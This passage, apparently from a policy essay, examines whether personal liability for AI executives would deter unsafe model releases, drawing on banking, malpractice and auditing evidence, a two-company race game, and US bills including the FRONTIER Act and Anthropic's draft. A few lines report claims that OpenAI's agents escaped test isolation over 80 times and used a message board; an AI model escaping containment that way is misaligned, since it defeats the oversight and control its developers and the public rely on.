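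A bank president who closes his bank while it can still repay everyone protects its depositors as well as himself. But he also stops lending, so solvent borrowers could lose their loans because he fears liability. One study found that extended liability deepened the fall in credit during downturns. An AI executive with unlimited liability might likewise withdraw a dangerous model early, but also some useful models that were safe enough.

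### What doctors do when patients can sue

The best evidence that liability can also waste effort comes from medicine. Defensive medicine is care that a doctor provides mainly to avoid a lawsuit, such as a scan that is very unlikely to find anything. Doctors may also order such scans because they are thorough, so researchers need to compare similar patients who differ in whether they can sue.

The economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied malpractice liability in the American military, where active-duty personnel treated on base can't sue. Their families can, and so can anyone the military sends to a civilian hospital. Using the records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013, Frakes and Gruber compared active-duty patients on and off base, with the other patients used to allow for differences between the two kinds of hospital. They also looked at what happened when base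 hospitals closed and patients who had been unable to sue moved to places where they could.

*Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), an NBER summary of work by Frakes and Gruber, reports that spending on hospital inpatients was about 5% lower when active-duty military patients couldn't sue, and diagnostic testing was 22% lower. Frakes and Gruber found no evidence that these patients did worse, as measured by deaths and readmissions. The published article, *Defensive Medicine* (2019), calls the 5% figure "suggestive". Military doctors are more likely to be salaried, and active-duty patients are healthier than average, so the effect elsewhere could be larger or smaller.

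A waste of 5% matters, but it is much smaller than critics of personal liability tend to imply. Doctors order more tests because patients can sue them for missing something a competent doctor would have found, but an AI executive who is liable only for dangers he knows about has a reason to order fewer. If a negligence rule made AI companies run 22% more safety tests, many people would call that a success, although tests that nobody expects to find anything would take researchers' time.

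Evidence that liability drives good people out of exposed jobs is weaker. Since the Uber prosecution, surveys of heads of information security, mostly run by companies that sell them software, have found that most respondents worry about personal liability. That worry could lead a security chief to resign or buy insurance, or it could help her get the budget she has been asking for. Surveys can't show whether the people who left were better than their replacements, or whether security got worse.

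### Would AI executives behave like bankers?

The banking studies measure ordinary losses. Some loans fail every year, so bankers soon learn what a bad one looks like, but AI executives have no past catastrophes to learn from. If an executive honestly believes that extra safety work would cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points instead of one, a sanction that applies after any catastrophe would have to be as bad for him as losing about $118bn, instead of $10bn, to make him do it. Such optimism may be common among people who choose to run AI companies.

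Personal liability was also closer in size to the potential losses in banking than it would be in AI. Under double liability, a shareholder could owe at most the face value of his shares on top of his original investment, which was a large amount relative to the losses of a small-town bank. An AI executive's fortune is tiny relative to the losses from a catastrophe, but he may be so rich that a loss that would have ruined a New England banker would hardly affect his life.

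In another proposal from banking, Logue et al. (2026) would take back a bank executive's pay as a civil penalty if his negligence substantially increased the risk of the bank's collapse. They argue that this is better than criminal punishment. It would reach a manager who never asked about a danger, because negligence doesn't require knowledge, and it would probably frighten away fewer careful people than prison would. But many AI executives make most of their money from shares they already own, so the penalty would make little difference to a founder unless it also covered the gain on his shares.

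Under double liability, regulators charged shareholders because the bank had failed, and didn't have to prove that anyone had known about the bad loans. Bankers therefore gained nothing from ignorance. Laws that punish AI executives only for what they know would lack this feature, which made double liability difficult to evade. AI companies also have no real equivalent of the New Jersey banks' depositors, since most of the people a dangerous model might harm have no deposit to withdraw. Any part of the 29% that came from calmer depositors would not carry over.

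Double liability was also unpopular. Many shareholders had no part in running their banks, and they had to pay during the Depression, when they were already short of money. States and Congress soon abandoned the rule. A law that charged AI executives and left ordinary shareholders alone would avoid some of that resentment.

The comparison works best for accidents that happen often and do limited damage. If OpenAI lost control of agents in tests more than 80 times, as California's lawsuit claims, escapes during testing are more like bad loans than like a catastrophe. Managers can see what caused the last one, and regulators can compare the records of different managers. Personal liability for carelessly isolated tests might well improve behaviour, as it seems to have done among New England's bankers. It would reduce the risk of catastrophe only to the extent that the same carelessness causes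 both escapes and catastrophes.

### Making care the easiest defence

A legislature can make careful behaviour the easiest way for a manager to protect herself. In the example of the dangerous capability, the main step was to require the test rather than wait for the executive to learn something. The requirement would still produce a checklist, and managers might neglect anything not on it. Regulators could limit this by adding new tests without warning, so that a company can't prepare a model for them the way the South Carolina teacher prepared her classes. They could also require companies to spend a minimum amount on open-ended searches for danger. An inspector could check the spending but could not easily judge the quality of the search.

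Someone other than the company should choose the tester. In the example, a test that misses three-quarters of dangerous models is worth $150m to the company, because in another 15% of cases it avoids a delay with a net cost of $1bn. It also exposes the public to $7.5bn more in expected harm. An auditor who wants the company's business next year will be tempted to offer the weaker test.

Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy for this in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment they published in 2013, some factories got an auditor assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of the auditors' measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and their factories cut pollution. If all AI developers paid into a similar fund, the verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act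 would depend less on any one developer.

Auditors see mainly what a company shows them, so staff need a safe way to report the rest. A chief executive who avoids asking about escapes is protected only while nobody tells him. California's SB 53 requires large developers to give employees who work on catastrophic risk an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers, and to pass the reports to officers and directors at least quarterly. These reports make it hard for directors to claim later that nobody told them. But SB 53 doesn't protect every engineer who notices a problem, and the agents' use of a message board at OpenAI might not have counted as a catastrophic danger.

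The protection should also cover managers who report their own mistakes. In the United States, pilots who unintentionally break a rule can report it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator will then normally not fine them or suspend their licences. Deliberate violations, crimes and accidents don't qualify. The regulator gives up some punishments but learns about many mistakes it would otherwise never have detected.

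The same defence would make testing cheaper for the AI executive. Suppose that disclosing a dangerous capability also led to an investigation of his earlier decisions, which would cost him $30m in legal fees and career damage. A positive result would then cost him $50m instead of $20m, raising the average cost of the test from $4m to $10m. If honest disclosure protected him from sanctions for earlier mistakes, the average would fall back towards $4m.

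The defence should apply only if an executive reports a danger promptly and stops the dangerous work until the problem is fixed. Otherwise, he could disclose the danger and then release the model anyway. Under this rule, OpenAI's on-call staff could have reported what they saw on 27 June without fear of punishment for missing earlier signs. A manager who read their report and let the run continue could not have used the defence.

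## Personal liability among competing companies

A manager who stops dangerous work until someone fixes the problem may fall behind a competitor that continues. The executive in the worked example gains $100m by releasing early even without competitors. If he expects another company to take his customers while he waits, he gains more from an early release, and a sanction that would have stopped him may no longer be enough.

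### Two companies and one choice

Suppose companies A and B are each ready to release a new model. Each chief executive can race, by releasing it now, or hold back until staff finish the safety work. The table gives the value of each outcome to the two executives, in points, and leaves out the harm to everyone else.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5 for A, 5 for B | 1 for A, 8 for B |
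| A races | 8 for A, 1 for B | 3 for A, 3 for B |

A's executive does better by racing, whatever B does. If B waits, he gets 8 by racing and 5 by waiting. If B races, he gets 3 by racing and 1 by waiting. B's executive is in the same position, so both race and get 3 each, although each would get 5 if both waited.

Now suppose the law punishes any executive who races, and let s be his expected loss from the punishment, in points. If regulators catch one breach in five, a penalty as bad as losing 15 points makes s equal to 3. When s is below 2, both executives still race. When it is above 3, both hold back, because even racing alone would leave an executive with fewer than 5 points. Nobody is then punished, and each executive ends up with 5 points instead of 3.

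When s is between 2 and 3, each company holds back only if the other races. At s = 2.5, a company that races alone gets 5.5, slightly more than the 5 it gets if both hold back. If both race, each gets only 0.5, less than the 1 it would get by letting its rival go ahead. So one company races and the other holds back, and the executive who fears prison less will probably be the one who races. If neither knows what the other will do, the only stable pattern is for each to race with probability 3 − s, which is one half here. At least one of them would then race three times in four.

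### When the law covers only one company

If the law covers A but not B, B races regardless of what A does. An expected sanction above 2 points then makes A's executive hold back, which leaves him with 1 point and his rival with 8. Without the law he would have had 3, so he has good reason to oppose or escape it.

A law that covers only one company can still make the public safer. If both companies' models carry the risks in the worked example (2% if released now, 1% if delayed), the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 4% if both release now, 3% if only B does, and 2% if both delay. A law covering A alone therefore achieves about half the risk reduction of a law covering both. It would do net harm only if being ahead made B more dangerous, raising B's own risk from 2% to more than about 3%.

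A's executive could also move the company. If the law applies only to companies based in the country and B is already outside it, leaving raises his payoff from 1 to 3. If the law currently covers both companies, leaving is worth 3 points to him because he can then race alone. Reincorporating in another US state wouldn't free him from a safety law.

The FRONTIER Act would probably still apply to a company that moved its head office to Dubai but kept its American customers, because the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives covers any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce". The company could avoid the Act only by giving up the American market, which would cost a company that sells subscriptions more than one that publishes its models' weights for free.

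Prison is harder to impose abroad than a sales ban. Countries generally extradite people only for conduct that is a crime in both places, and few have any offence of releasing an unsafe AI model. In 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, at the request of American prosecutors. She fought extradition for almost three years and went home after reaching a deal with the prosecutors. An executive who stays in a country that won't extradite him avoids even an arrest like hers. The superintelligence ban's maximum prison sentence of 20 years would therefore constrain American executives much more than Chinese ones.

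The United States has more influence over foreign developers through the chips they need. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November to address a loophole that let Chinese developers rent computing power on restricted chips through data centres in other countries. Such controls slow a rival company without threatening anyone who works there with prison.

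### What Congress has done

A federal law could cover every American developer, but Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by the start of December 2026 (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). No federal statute yet makes an executive personally liable for releasing an unsafe model. Much of the argument in Congress concerns pre-emption, the power of federal law to override state law.

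In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican state bill requiring safety plans and incident reports. The bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

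In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its pre-emption of state laws would make it do more harm than good. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting.

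That would affect some forms of personal liability more than others. A state law like the June 2024 draft of SB 1047, which required an officer to certify the company's safety work to a state agency, would probably fall under the ban on new disclosure duties. A state could perhaps still make it a crime to run a hacking test without isolating it, since such a law would not require a disclosure, audit or report. State laws that apply to everyone, such as those against fraud and hacking, would remain in force.

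In the two-company game, pre-emption is harmless if the federal law imposes an expected sanction at least as large as the one it removes. If a state had set the expected sanction, s, at 4 and Congress replaced it with a fine on the company that costs the executive 1, both companies would go back to racing.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating another bill. It would give developers a duty of care to prevent catastrophes and let the government block some unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Neither report mentions penalties for individuals. By then the talks had already run into trouble over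 how far to go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*).

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, and Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would let a state add a personal sanction to a federal one. But Trump suggested in September that he wouldn't sign new AI rules, and the Democratic majorities, at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate, are short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

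### Promises to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay urging a slower pace of AI development. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him. On 14 September Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

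The two-company game suggests an answer, because a rule that holds both companies back raises each executive's score from 3 points to 5, whereas holding back alone is ruinous. The executives may also be afraid of what they are building.

Investors seem to have expected a common slowdown to be less profitable than the game assumes. Reuters reported that AI-related shares fell around the world on the Monday after the statements, when on the game's assumption they should have risen. Some of the fall may have come from fear of the technology itself, since an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a warning that it could kill everyone. But if holding back together is worth only 2 points to each executive, the sanction has to exceed 6 to prevent a race, and the executives would prefer racing together to a common rule.

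An essay isn't binding, and in a single round each executive does best by promising to hold back and then racing while the other keeps his word. A promise can hold without a law if the executives face the same choice with every new model. If both companies race forever after one breach, an executive who breaks his promise gains 3 points once (8 instead of 5) and loses 2 in each later round. He therefore keeps his promise if he thinks the chance of another round is at least 60%, and breaks it if he thinks the next model will settle the race.

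Even a modest personal sanction helps when the race is repeated. With s at 1, which is too weak to stop a single race, an executive who breaks the promise gains only 2 points and then loses 3 in each later round, so he keeps it if the chance of another round is at least 40%. The rival must also be able to see the breach, but a company can train and use a model internally for months before outsiders know it exists.

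A common duty could require each chief executive to certify, for example, how much computing the company had used for training that quarter. The executive would know the figure or could easily get it, so a lie about it would be easier to prove than a lie about whether a model is safe. Congress would have to write the duty into law, partly because competitors who privately agree to slow down their products may be breaking antitrust law, under which individuals can go to prison for up to ten years. Prosecutors mostly use that power against price-fixing, but an executive's lawyers would probably still advise against signing a private agreement to slow down.

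### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Amodei's own company, Anthropic, was showing members of Congress a quite different proposal, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under the draft federal bill, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department and paid by the developers would review each company and its models. If the evaluators found an imminent risk of catastrophe, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

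No published account of the draft, including Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), describes a fine, ban or prison sentence for an individual. The framework behind it, which Anthropic (2026) published in June, doesn't include any either. A developer would have to name the officer "primarily accountable" for its safety framework and certify each year that it had complied, but the civil penalties would fall on the company and rise with its worldwide revenue. Those fines might discourage the company from racing if they were large enough, but Anthropic's framework doesn't give a figure.

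The draft would still expose executives to punishment indirectly, but only after a judge issued an order against the company. Such an order also binds the company's officers once they know about it, and a judge can jail anyone who deliberately disobeys it.

Anthropic's stated reason for relying on courts is to prevent abuse by the government. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for a power to block dangerous models, but also for rules "carefully designed to prevent government overreach". The company has reason to worry, because the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, says courts should apply a meaningful standard, though not one so high that nobody ever uses the power. The blogger thezvi quotes his defence in *Anthropic Does Not Understand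 Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and replies that the company appears to be putting its business interests first.

Other critics doubt that the courts could act. Nathan Calvin, the lawyer who summarised SB 1047's amendments, thinks it would be harder to stop a model than it is now, because the department would need to explain in detail why nothing short of a halt would prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer. Charlie Bullock objects that the government wouldn't license the evaluators, so they would compete to offer developers the least troublesome review. thezvi collects both comments in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino says the company is still working on that problem and plans to narrow the draft's pre-emption of state laws.

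Relying only on orders to stop has a further weakness. Suppose a judge halts half of the companies that race, and a halted company ends up where it would have been if it had held back. Against a rival that holds back, racing then yields 8 points half the time and 5 the other half, while holding back always yields 5, so the executive loses nothing by trying. To deter him, a halt would have to leave him more than 3 points worse off than holding back would have. A personal penalty for the conduct that led to the order could do this.

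### Executives who don't expect to be punished

So far the executives have believed in the sanction. Some may not, and a longer sentence won't always change their minds.

An executive may think that winning the race will protect him from prosecution, because the government will depend on his company or because he'll be too powerful to prosecute. Racing alone is then still worth 8 points to him, however long the sentence. He expects punishment only if both companies race and neither wins. Raising s above 2 makes him hold back if his rival races, but no sanction does if his rival waits. If he thinks he has only an even chance of escaping punishment after a win, a sanction worth more than 6 would be enough to make him hold back in both cases.

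He may also hope for a pardon. The president can pardon federal crimes, including ones that prosecutors haven't charged yet. Changpeng Zhao, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, pleaded guilty in 2023 to failing to maintain an effective programme against money laundering and served four months in prison. Trump pardoned him in October 2025. An AI executive who has heard Trump call the danger of an AI takeover a "hoax" might reasonably expect sympathy. If he thinks a pardon is 50% likely, an expected sanction of 5 falls to 2.5, and one company will probably race.

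The president can't pardon state crimes or cancel a victim's claim for damages. An executive who expects a presidential pardon could still be prosecuted in California. This is an argument against letting a federal AI law replace state offences, since the president could then cancel every criminal penalty.

A sincere executive may race because he thinks his rival would do worse. Anthropic has long argued that careful developers should be at the frontier if others will be there anyway, and its share prospectus lists "existential risks to humanity" among its risk factors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Suppose letting a reckless rival race alone feels 4 points worse to such an executive, so that holding back against a racer is worth −3 instead of 1. With s at 4, he races if his rival races, because −1 is better than −3, but he holds back if his rival does,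 because racing alone is worth only 4. A longer sentence would get him to hold back regardless once s passed 6, but with s at 4 it would be enough to convince him that the same law binds his rival.

Trials also come late. A jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief, six years after the data theft he concealed. If each year of delay makes a punishment seem 20% lighter, one worth 10 points seems worth only about 2.6 after six years. The 10-point punishment would prevent the race if it came immediately, but with a six-year delay, one company still races.

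### Orders that take effect at once

Executives who barely think about a trial in 2032 may still care about losing their jobs next month. If a ban from running an AI company takes effect within weeks, the delay barely weakens it as a deterrent, and a regulator can impose it without waiting for a jury. But a ban alone doesn't end the race between companies, because the next chief executive faces the same choice about whether to keep racing.

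An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, binds the company no matter who runs it. If an executive ignored an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, the attorney general could go straight to a federal court. If the attorney general showed that someone had broken the order or was about to, the judge would have to enforce it, without the usual proof of irreparable harm. Thezvi reports that eight states suing OpenAI want an injunction against any further testing of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards. On Calvin's reading, Anthropic's draft might have prevented a state from enforcing such an order.

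An injunction still depends on someone outside the company learning of the danger in time. But once a judge has issued one, the chief executive's beliefs matter less. Even if he is sure that victory will protect him, he needs engineers to train the model and keep the servers running. They too would risk jail for knowingly helping him disobey, and few of them can expect a presidential pardon.
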